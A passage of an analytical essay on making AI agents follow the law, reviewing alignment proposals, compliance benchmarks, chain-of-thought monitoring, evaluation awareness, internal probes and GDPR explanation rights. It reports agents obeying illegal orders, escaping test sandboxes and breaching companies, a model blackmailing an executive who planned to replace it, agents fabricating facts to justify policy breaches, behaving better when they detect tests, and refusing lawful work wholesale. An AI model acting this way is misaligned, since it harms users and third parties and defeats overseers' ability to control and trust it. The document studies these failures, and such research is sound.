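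The second applies lawyers' methods of interpretation, even to texts that are not laws. Suppose a company instructs its assistant to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. The instruction doesn't specify whether combining public facts invades privacy. A system that used legal methods would compare the request with similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose.

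The third bases the design of AI systems on legal relationships. The law of agency, meaning the law on people who act for others, already deals with employees and representatives who know more than the person they serve. An assistant designed this way would spend its user's money only as she had authorized, avoid conflicts of interest, and ask her when an instruction was unclear.

A system can succeed on one pathway and fail on another. For example, an assistant might be perfectly loyal to its user while helping her hide income from the tax authority. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound because the law doesn't address many things that matter. They want it to supplement other safety work and the regulation of AI companies.

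### How the law gets into a model

Law can enter a language model at several stages.

1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes statutes, judgments and legal treatises. This teaches it a good deal about what the law says, but gives it no particular tendency to obey.
2. Developers write a specification, which describes in ordinary language how the model should behave. It may mention the law in general or include particular legal principles.
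3. Developers turn the specification into training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a copy of the model criticises a draft answer against one principle, the model revises the answer, and developers train a new model on the revisions. That model then produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.
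4. Some systems go through the relevant parts of the specification when they are in use, before they produce an answer.
5. An agent can also look up current law, and a filter can block requests or actions that appear illegal.

An agent that looks up the amended regulation can apply a new savings limit immediately, unlike a model that only matches past decisions. But having the text does not ensure that the agent will follow it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how much difference it makes to put the relevant legislation in an agent's instructions and tell it to comply.

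None of these stages makes the model interpretable. The claimant's lawyer could read the specification and still not know whether it had affected the decision about her client.

### What the developers' documents say

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec said that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "comply with applicable laws" was a platform rule in the February 2025 version. Platform rules rank above instructions from developers, which rank above those from users, so a company that builds a product on the model is not supposed to be able to switch the rule off.

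This ranking is called the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow the chain of command, not to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. The law ranks high in this scheme because OpenAI put it there, so a model's duty to obey a statute depends on OpenAI's decision in a way that a citizen's duty doesn't depend on her employer's.

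Anthropic's 2023 constitution included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues report that the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts, though they still count it among the specifications that include legal principles. The revision also tries to give more guidance on what to do when values conflict, which they thought the original handled poorly.

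A rule to comply with applicable laws does not specify which laws apply or how to read them, and it does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models with illegal instructions from a chief executive, and found that some refused every time while others carried them out every time.

### When judges read the same rule differently

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 plays a robot that operates a lift under Asimov's laws. A couple wants to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, apparently unaware of it. GPT-4 locks them in the lift for their own safety, then later releases them, reasoning that keeping them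 there might do more harm than good. Both decisions are defensible readings of the law, so the law doesn't settle what the robot should do.

To measure how common such differences are, the researchers rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules and had five language models from three families judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85 per cent.

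They then tested whether legal methods of interpretation would bring the judges closer together. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges who give each verdict. If all five agree, D is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97. The researchers scored 5,000 conversations under each of the five rules with the most disagreement, first with no advice on interpretation and then with each of 12 strategies. One strategy told the judges to read the rule narrowly, as textualist lawyers do, and another told them to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The other ten came from the canons of construction, the maxims that courts use to interpret statutes.

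The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no interpretive strategy. Most of the strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit, so a developer could not simply pick one strategy and apply it to every rule.

Rewriting the rules worked better. In a separate test, a single model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, while another program searched for wordings that made the verdicts agree. For a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity", average disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Disagreement would be 0.413 if one of the 12 verdicts differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in only about one conversation in twelve.

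Another rule shows more clearly what was lost to reach this agreement. It originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the new version only forbids answers that promote or condone them. An answer about baking bread does nothing to oppose torture, so strict and relaxed readers could easily disagree about whether it complied with the old wording, but it clearly complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty to oppose something requires more than a duty not to support it. A developer could drop the stronger duty to reduce noise in the training data, without the vote a legislature would need.

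He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what a rule's writer intended. Their judges were also fairly small models, and larger ones may agree more often. But it seems unlikely that any model could find a precise meaning in "humanity's benefit" if the people who wrote the phrase didn't give it one.

### Which country's law, and whose reading of it?

An agent for the benefits office would follow the law of the country that runs the office. It is harder to say which law a private agent should follow. A firm in Berlin might use a model from California, running on servers in Ireland, to reject a job applicant in Texas. Any of these places could claim that its law applies, and someone must also decide whether the developer, the user, a legislature or a court gets to choose.

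Lawyers already have rules for deciding which country's law applies, and an agent could apply them using contracts, location data and a database of each country's laws. Kolt and colleagues want researchers to test whether agents do this accurately. This approach is reasonable for ordinary cases, since companies that trade abroad face the same problem every day.

Scale makes interpretation more troublesome. A solicitor who misreads a regulation harms her clients until a court corrects her, but a widely used model that misreads it gives everyone who relies on it the same wrong answer. The courts may then see few cases because so many people have followed that answer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. This would help if agents recognised which cases were hard, but the lift example gives some reason to doubt it.

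### Unjust laws and the value of disobedience

Some laws do not deserve obedience. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure what it should do about a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. If agents refused to apply every law they judged unfair, they would be choosing which laws governed people, and the same law might bind one person and not another. One possible answer is to train agents on international human rights as well, and let these override domestic law. That would rule out obeying the worst laws, but human rights treaties are broadly worded, so someone would still have to interpret them.

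Agents may also be too obedient in small matters. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade even unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules.

Hildebrandt goes further, objecting that a rule nobody can disobey is not law at all. People who disobey a law sometimes persuade others that it is wrong. Kolt and colleagues take this objection seriously. They cite Seth Lazar's view that the "resistibility" of law is valuable, and note that legislatures usually write laws expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would obey it even when a passenger needed to get to a hospital.

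Much depends on whether an agent declines to help a person or prevents her from acting. Suppose the claimant's assistant refuses to submit a claim that leaves out her sister's money. If she can fill in the form herself, she loses some convenience but can still defend her reading of the rule before a tribunal. But if the office accepts claims only through approved assistants, she loses the chance to test the rule. An assistant that took the risk O'Keefe and colleagues are willing to allow could submit her claim with a note explaining the disputed money, which would be better than either outcome.

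The objection is much weaker for agents that work for the state, because a government does not need room to break its own laws in the way that citizens may need room to resist a government. This is another reason to start with these agents and to be slower to require every private assistant to police its user.

### Who should write the specification?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate standard for AI than values chosen by developers, because democratic institutions made it. Training a model to follow the law instead of such values reduces a company's discretion, but the company still decides which laws to emphasise, how the model should interpret them, and what happens when they conflict with its other instructions.

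Abiri objects to this discretion even when companies use it well. Anthropic wrote its constitution for humanity in general, and he thinks only a particular political community can give such a document authority. He compares Anthropic with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts as a supreme court would, but applies standards that Facebook wrote.

He proposes a public constitution for AI. A country would first educate people about the subject and collect their proposals. A smaller group of experts and representatives would then draft the text in private, where they could bargain, and the public would debate and ratify it. Every sufficiently powerful model used in the country would have to be trained on the ratified text, whether a company or the state ran it. People who thought a system had violated the constitution could sue in an AI Court, whose rulings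 would become examples for training later models. For instance, the court might find that a lending system had discriminated by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and later models would learn to avoid the same discrimination.

Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges its difficulties. Constant retraining would be too expensive, so rulings would mostly shape the next generation of models, and someone who won her case might help future applicants more than herself. Developers might not bother to adapt their models for small countries. In the United States, companies could argue that the government was compelling their speech.

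Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have tried a modest version of public drafting. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races and religions, but also that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. One proposed that AI must protect its own existence no matter what. The organisers filtered out many conflicts and kept statements with broad support, but He et al. complain that principles such as choosing the "most acceptable" response were still too vague to guide anyone.

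This may be a lasting problem for Abiri's proposal. Large groups usually agree more easily on broad principles than on precise ones, and the judge models disagreed most about some of the broadest. His AI Court could make the principles more precise over time, as ordinary courts do, so it probably matters more to the scheme than the ratification vote does.

### Learning to pass the test

Hernandez Delgado doubts that training can make an agent follow the law in any lasting way. Her main worry, which she calls "performative compliance", is that an agent may learn to act lawfully during evaluation and act differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour to pass them, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail unprompted and, in some cases, despite explicit prohibitions.

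She also thinks the proposal faces a dilemma. If developers train an agent on the letter of the law, it may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. If they train it on the spirit, the agent must judge what the law is for, which requires the same contested values the proposal was meant to avoid.

The dilemma seems overstated. Although judges disagree about the purposes of statutes, the text, the record of debates and earlier decisions rule out many readings. An agent asked to do "what is good" has much less to go on. Her first worry is more serious, but it applies to any standard a developer might choose. It counts against the claim that law is an easier target than human values, but it doesn't show that law is a worse one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default.

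Performative compliance illustrates the difference between complying and conforming. Kolt and colleagues discuss designing systems to take what H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's conduct rather than merely avoiding sanctions. But good behaviour in tests cannot confirm that a system accepts the law in this way, because a system that had only learned to recognise tests would behave the same way.

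Hernandez Delgado recommends better tests, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model represents itself, and controls that monitor agents after release and restrict what they can do. The controls are probably the most useful, because they do not depend on successful training. The benefits office could let its agent recommend a freeze but give it no access to the payment system. An agent that had only learned to look lawful could still mislead the official who decided, but it could not stop anyone's rent payments by itself.

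### Following the law and respecting the claimant

Even an agent that followed the law perfectly might do little for the claimant's agency. Suppose the regulations let the office freeze payments for 30 days without giving reasons. The agent confirms that the conditions are met and freezes her payments, though it would have refused an order to freeze them for 31 days. She still doesn't know what the office suspects, so she can't respond to it.

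Respecting a person's agency can also conflict with following the law. For example, a neighbour's letter might prompt an investigation into a woman. A caseworker who quietly showed her the letter would be treating her as someone able to respond to it, but would probably be breaking a duty of confidence, so a law-following agent would keep the letter secret.

The aims of respecting agency and following the law overlap where the law itself protects people as agents, by requiring notice, reasons or a hearing. An AI agent that followed such a law would have to tell the claimant why the office had frozen her payments, and it could not ignore her reply. But language models can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, and Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for explaining AI systems often fail to capture the reasons for their outputs. The agent might send her a letter that met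 every formal requirement but blamed her late report, when the real reason was that she had moved house. She would then use her appeal to explain the late report instead of challenging the real reason.

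## Whether AI agents obey the law, and whether anyone can tell why

Before letting an AI agent handle anyone's rent money, the benefits office would want to know how often such agents break the law. The claimant would also want to know whether the legal ground in her letter influenced the decision. Researchers have made more progress on the office's question. In their tests from 2025 and 2026, agents' compliance ranged from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

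### Harmless requests with an unlawful option

Lichkovski and colleagues built EU-Agent-Bench from office requests that never ask for anything illegal. For example, a manager might ask an agent to send customer data to a marketing firm, and the agent must then choose whether to include people who had not consented. The agent acts by filling in a software tool's settings, which a program checks against a list of unlawful values with citations to EU law. The scoring is unusually hard to dispute because no person or model has to judge whether the agent behaved well.

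The researchers wrote 60 requests about data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct, then generated variations to make 600. They ran each request ten times on seven models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3 per cent of trials, and Qwen3 14B did worst, with 38.1 per cent. Each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the ranking of the models in between is unreliable. The smallest of three Qwen models beat the other two, so larger models were not reliably better. When the researchers gave Gemini the relevant legislation and told it to comply, its score hardly changed.

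The scores may be somewhat too low. The researchers discarded every trial in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, which in one category left only about 30 per cent of trials. If an agent declined to act because of the legal problem, its trial would have been discarded instead of counted as lawful. The test also covered only the agent's first response, so an agent that asked what the law allowed could not act on the answer.

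### Orders that conflict with the law

LARA, a tool that the Aithos Foundation released in May 2026, tests something closer to an illegal order. It gives an agent a job and an instruction that, in the circumstances, the agent can follow only by breaking the EU's AI Act or its data protection regulation. In one scenario, a company tells its customer service agent to try to sell everyone an upgrade. An elderly woman who lives alone then writes in, worried by a routine low-battery notice. Using her confusion to make a sale would break the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. Every model expressed concern for her and then pressed her to buy.

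*No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* reports the results of running twelve models through ten scenarios, with more than 3,000 runs in total. Average compliance ranged from 7 per cent to 54 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. The AI Act bans inferring emotions at work, but no model passed a scenario in which a team leader asks how engaged his staff seem from their messages.

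The test is deliberately hard. A second model plays the customer or manager, reads the agent's private reasoning, and looks for ways to overcome any reluctance. Aithos therefore warns that the rates do not show how agents would behave in ordinary use. Nobody had told these agents to obey the law. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, Aithos ordered them to obey the law, gave them its text, and described the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31 to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent.

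One reader objected that the agents still had instructions to act illegally, so they had not broken the law on their own. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI for exactly this kind of conflict between the law and an order.

Aithos also compared the agents' behaviour with their developers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2 per cent of runs, Grok 4.3 broke its developer's in 79 per cent, and nine of the 16 models broke theirs in more than half of their runs. These figures are rougher, because no lawyer corrected the judge models' verdicts and most of the policies address customers, not the model. Still, the result for Opus 4.8 suggests that a developer can get high compliance with at least some written rules.

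### Telling lawful requests from unlawful ones

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on LARA. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) avoided this weakness by including requests that the agent had no reason to refuse. They asked six agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the front pages of 1,895 popular websites, 269 of which do not forbid scraping. The other 1,626 forbid it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may fetch.

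When the agents received only the request, five respected almost none of the prohibitions, and Grok 4.20 respected 11 per cent. Given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service 82.8 per cent of the time, but its compliance was only 14.2 per cent. With the full text pasted into the request, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all exceeded 70 per cent compliance.

The agents' stated reasons help explain this. In nearly 70 per cent of the violations for which an agent gave a reason, it disregarded the terms and said that robots.txt allowed scraping. In another 18.5 per cent, it misread the terms as permission. Many of these agents had apparently looked up the rules but got them wrong.

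Comparing refusals on the two kinds of website gives a rough measure of how much the prohibition itself mattered.

| | Refused where scraping was forbidden | Refused where it was not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to obey the terms | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, terms pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Claude, told to ignore the terms | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, terms pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
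| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

Claude's 99.7 per cent compliance rate is the highest in the study but the least informative, because an instruction to ignore the terms led it to refuse almost everything, whatever the website's rules were. The human participants, who decided whether to press a button that would scrape a site, refused far more often than the agents did after a plain request, but they were not much better than chance at refusing the right sites. When Claude and Gemini were shown the terms, they distinguished sites that prohibited scraping from sites that allowed it much better than people did.

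*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also tested both lawful and unlawful requests. It used four scenarios from corporate law in which circumstances make a routine action illegal. For example, an employee can normally edit a document, but doing so during an investigation may be illegal. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Others did much worse, and some refused too often. This is probably the most encouraging result for law-following AI, because an agent could not succeed just by recognising requests that sounded criminal. However, the scenarios all come from one field of law, so they provide little evidence about how agents would perform in others, such as housing benefit.

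### When a fine becomes a price

Okamoto and colleagues asked twelve models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time.

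The researchers then told the agents that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, and it returned to 100 per cent when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. If "unlikely" means a 20 per cent chance and "likely" means 80 per cent, as the researchers assumed, the expected fines are

0.2 × $2,400 = $480 and 0.8 × $7,200 = $5,760

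Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so it pays in the first case but not in the second. O'Keefe and colleagues would expect an AI henchman to break the rule only when doing so pays. However, five of the twelve models still complied 100 per cent of the time when the fine was small, so agents do not have to treat a fine as the price of breaking the law.

The study's overall compliance rates, which run from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, are harder to interpret because they average over three wordings of the rule, one of which told the agent that certification was not mandatory. An agent given that wording hardly broke the law by choosing the cheaper supplier. An urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less, but this finding needs similar caution because the instructions in that test mentioned the regulation only neutrally. More worryingly, deadlines still lowered most models' compliance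 after the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user requested. Only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely.

One very simple remedy was to ask the agent, "Can you double-check that?" Agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, while most of those that had followed it kept to their choice. The benefits office could have its software ask this before every freeze.

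### Why the results differ so much

Pressure explains much of the difference. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of workplace tasks from privacy laws, security standards and similar rules. Without pressure, six models scored between 94 and 99 per cent for compliance. When the person making the request claimed senior authority, their scores fell by an average of 48.8 points, and GPT-5's fell from 99.1 to 40.2 per cent.

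An office that tested its agent only with routine requests could therefore conclude that the agent almost always obeys the law. Authority is also the worst kind of pressure for an agent to give in to if we care about the rule of law, because an illegal order that affects thousands of claimants usually comes from someone senior.

How developers assemble an agent matters too. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 72.1 per cent under heavy pressure when it worked alone, alternating between reasoning and acting, but 38.5 per cent in a team of agents that divided up the task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent attended to its own part and none kept track of the rules. Language models generated the tasks, so some may be unrealistic.

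Newer models sometimes do better. In *I must delete the evidence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considered the signs of fraud and violence in a company's messages and then suppressed the evidence, while the later GPT-5.2 refused every time. But recent models also did badly on LARA. Developers seem to have had more success getting models to avoid obvious crimes than to obey technical prohibitions, and most of the rules that protect the benefits claimant are technical.

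Researchers also count different things as failures. LARA failed an agent that warned the team leader about analysing his staff's emotions but then did the analysis anyway. A court would probably also count this as a failure, but an office might still prefer that agent to one that gave no warning.

### Tests of support for people's own judgement

A lawful assistant can still leave its user less able to decide for herself. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage her to learn, avoid manipulating her values and keep social boundaries. If the claimant asked for help with her appeal, an assistant that did well on these tests would ask what she wanted from the appeal, explain the rule in dispute and let her decide whether to accept a settlement.

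Support for agency was generally low to moderate and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, a serious weakness that a single average would have hidden. Language models both wrote the test questions and scored the answers, and people may disagree with the definition of support used. For example, a benefits claimant with a deadline tomorrow might reasonably want a finished letter rather than an explanation of benefits law.

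In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them.

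Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a developer that trained a model to win approval could make the problem worse. But the researchers measured only the potential for harm and could not see what happened to people afterwards. For example, someone who copied a message word for word may have agreed with all of it.

### Unauthorised actions outside the tests

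During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

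*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents trade honesty and confidentiality against finishing a task, notes an oddity in METR's report. Agents that had already escaped their confined environment refused to email a real person, reasoning that the contact was probably unwanted. A person who cared about permission would presumably have hesitated to escape as well. The agents may have learned separate habits for dealing with people and with computers. Anyone who had tested only how they handled email would have thought them scrupulous.

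### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

If agents reliably wrote down why they acted, it would be easy to tell whether they were complying with a rule or only conforming to it. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that precedes the answer. In the supplier study, 96 per cent of the violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer who read it would have had some warning of most of them. But reasoning that mentions a rule may not describe what led the agent to its choice.

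Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to C, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The benefits agent could likewise take a change of address into account but write only about a late report.

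Later work was more encouraging about difficult tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. When a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing. Monitoring the written reasoning would therefore help with a decision that required the agent to combine several periods of earnings and three regulations, but less with a simple freeze, which the agent could probably decide without writing anything.

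Agents also invent facts that make an action look lawful. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined older models from OpenAI and Anthropic in simulated customer service. For 26 per cent of the 227 actions that broke company policy, the agent first told the customer something false that would have justified the action, such as that she had booked within the past 24 hours. It did this for none of the 667 permitted actions. An official who read only the agent's explanation would have seen the policy applied correctly, but to false facts. In the booking example, he could have caught this by checking the booking date.

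Searching for an admission of dishonesty would work less well. *Trilemma* warns that a monitor looking for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of the misconduct the paper observed, because agents had usually redescribed the action as acceptable in their reasoning before they acted. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is reportedly harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models.

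### Agents that recognise a test

Hernandez Delgado's worry about performative compliance depends on whether models can tell a test from real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

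An AI model's ability to tell tests from real situations can affect its behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

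In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model also wrote more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered its reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief, the rate changed too. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, though nobody can say exactly how much.

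An agent's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, the violations on LARA and ScrapeBench may understate those they would commit in real use. But an agent may also break rules more freely in a scenario it treats as fiction, so researchers cannot correct the scores by a fixed amount.

### Reading the model's internal states

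Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model instead of the text it writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a logistic regression like the one that scored the claimant, except that its input is the model's internal activity rather than her file. Researchers fit its weights to examples of honest and dishonest answers so that the dishonest ones score high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

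Those figures would be less impressive at the benefits office, because most of the flagged letters could be honest. If 20 of the agent's 10,000 letters were deceptive, the probe would flag about 19 of them and about 100 honest ones. Reading those 119 letters would still be far less work than reading all 10,000. Researchers would also have to retest the probe on benefits letters, since it may respond to some feature other than deception in the examples used to build it.

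*The Agent Knew* claims that an agent's unauthorised actions can be predicted from its internal states, and that intervening on those states can stop them. The researchers tested four openly available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Lack of information was not why the agents broke the rules. When the researchers showed them a true log of their actions before they reported on them, the rate of one kind of false report fell only from 80 to 71 per cent.

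Researchers can use similar methods when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code differently whenever it recognised a test. They then suppressed this recognition by adding numbers to the model's internal activity, and the model behaved as it would in real use. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour themselves, but an office that bought an agent would lack this knowledge.

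Tracing the steps of a calculation is more ambitious. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic mapped how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not how it had reached the answer. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a benefits case.

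These methods all require access to the model's internal numbers. An office that rents a model over the internet usually has no such access, so it would depend on the developer to run the checks.

### What would show that a legal reason produced a decision

Suppose the law ends housing support for anyone with savings above £16,000, and the agent continues payments to a claimant with £12,000. The decision is lawful, but the agent may only have copied similar past decisions. Several checks together could give good evidence that the agent's decision depended on the limit.

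1. Change the law and keep the file the same. If the limit falls to £10,000, the agent should stop the payments. Examiners should also try invented limits that the agent cannot have met in training.
2. Change things that the law ignores, such as a manager's wishes, the likelihood of an audit or the claimant's name. The decision should stay the same.
3. Run these checks on realistic files inside the office's normal system, so that the agent has as few signs as possible that it is in a test.
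4. Ask someone to predict the agent's decisions in new cases from the reasons it gives. If the reasons are real, the predictions should usually be right.
5. Where the developer allows access, find the model's internal representation of the limit and alter it. The decision should change as if the written limit had changed.

ScrapeBench already includes a simple version of the comparison between different rules. When the terms were pasted in, Claude's refusals depended heavily on what a website prohibited. But Claude also refused almost everything when told to ignore the terms, so it would have failed the second check. The supplier study applies that check to penalties, and Gemini 3 Flash failed it badly.

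Passing all five would show that the agent's decisions depend on the law across many cases. It would not show that the agent takes Hart's internal point of view, but nobody can be certain that a caseworker does either. The office may need only an agent that the law dependably guides, because that would largely answer Tasioulas's worry about untested cases.

The claimant's letter should be checked separately, because an agent that usually follows the law could still have given her the wrong reason. Her expert could run her file through the agent 100 times, since its output may vary, and then do the same with one fact changed at a time. Suppose the agent froze her payments in 92 runs with the original file, 90 without the late report and only 8 without the change of address. The letter would then have been wrong to give the late report as the reason. The expert would not need access to the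 model's internal numbers, but the office would have to keep the version of the agent that wrote to her, with the instructions it had that day, and let the expert use it.

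## What the law entitles a person to be told

The claimant's expert can test the office's model only if the office agrees or the law compels it to. In the European Union, the claimant can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used her data. In the United States, a refused borrower can demand the lender's main reasons, but a defendant in Wisconsin has little right to learn how a secret method produced his score.

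### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or when she explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences.

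Neither article mentions explaining a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and recitals are part of the preamble to an EU law. They help courts interpret the law but do not create rights by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that people had a right only to general information about how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information had to be good enough for people to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

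In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave bases the case for explanations on "cognitive sovereignty", a person's interest in understanding herself and her surroundings. He thinks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions could protect this interest considerably, but are too narrow and ambiguous on their own. Their narrowness matters to a benefits claimant because they may not cover the model she most needs to understand. Bygrave observes that systems for calculating benefits mostly apply fixed rules, so machine learning has little role in them. It is more useful to governments for deciding where to look for misuse of public money, and choosing whom to investigate may not count as a "decision" under the rules.

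### When a score is itself a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her credit score and described its methods in broad terms, but said that the facts it counted and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

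Many lawyers would have accepted that last point at the time. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe a bank whose algorithm scores applicants and passes each score to an employee as a recommendation. They say the law on explaining algorithms is mainly concerned with the employee's final decision. On that view, nobody would have had to explain OQ's score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached its figure.

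The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this result. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions in Article 22 to calculate such scores.

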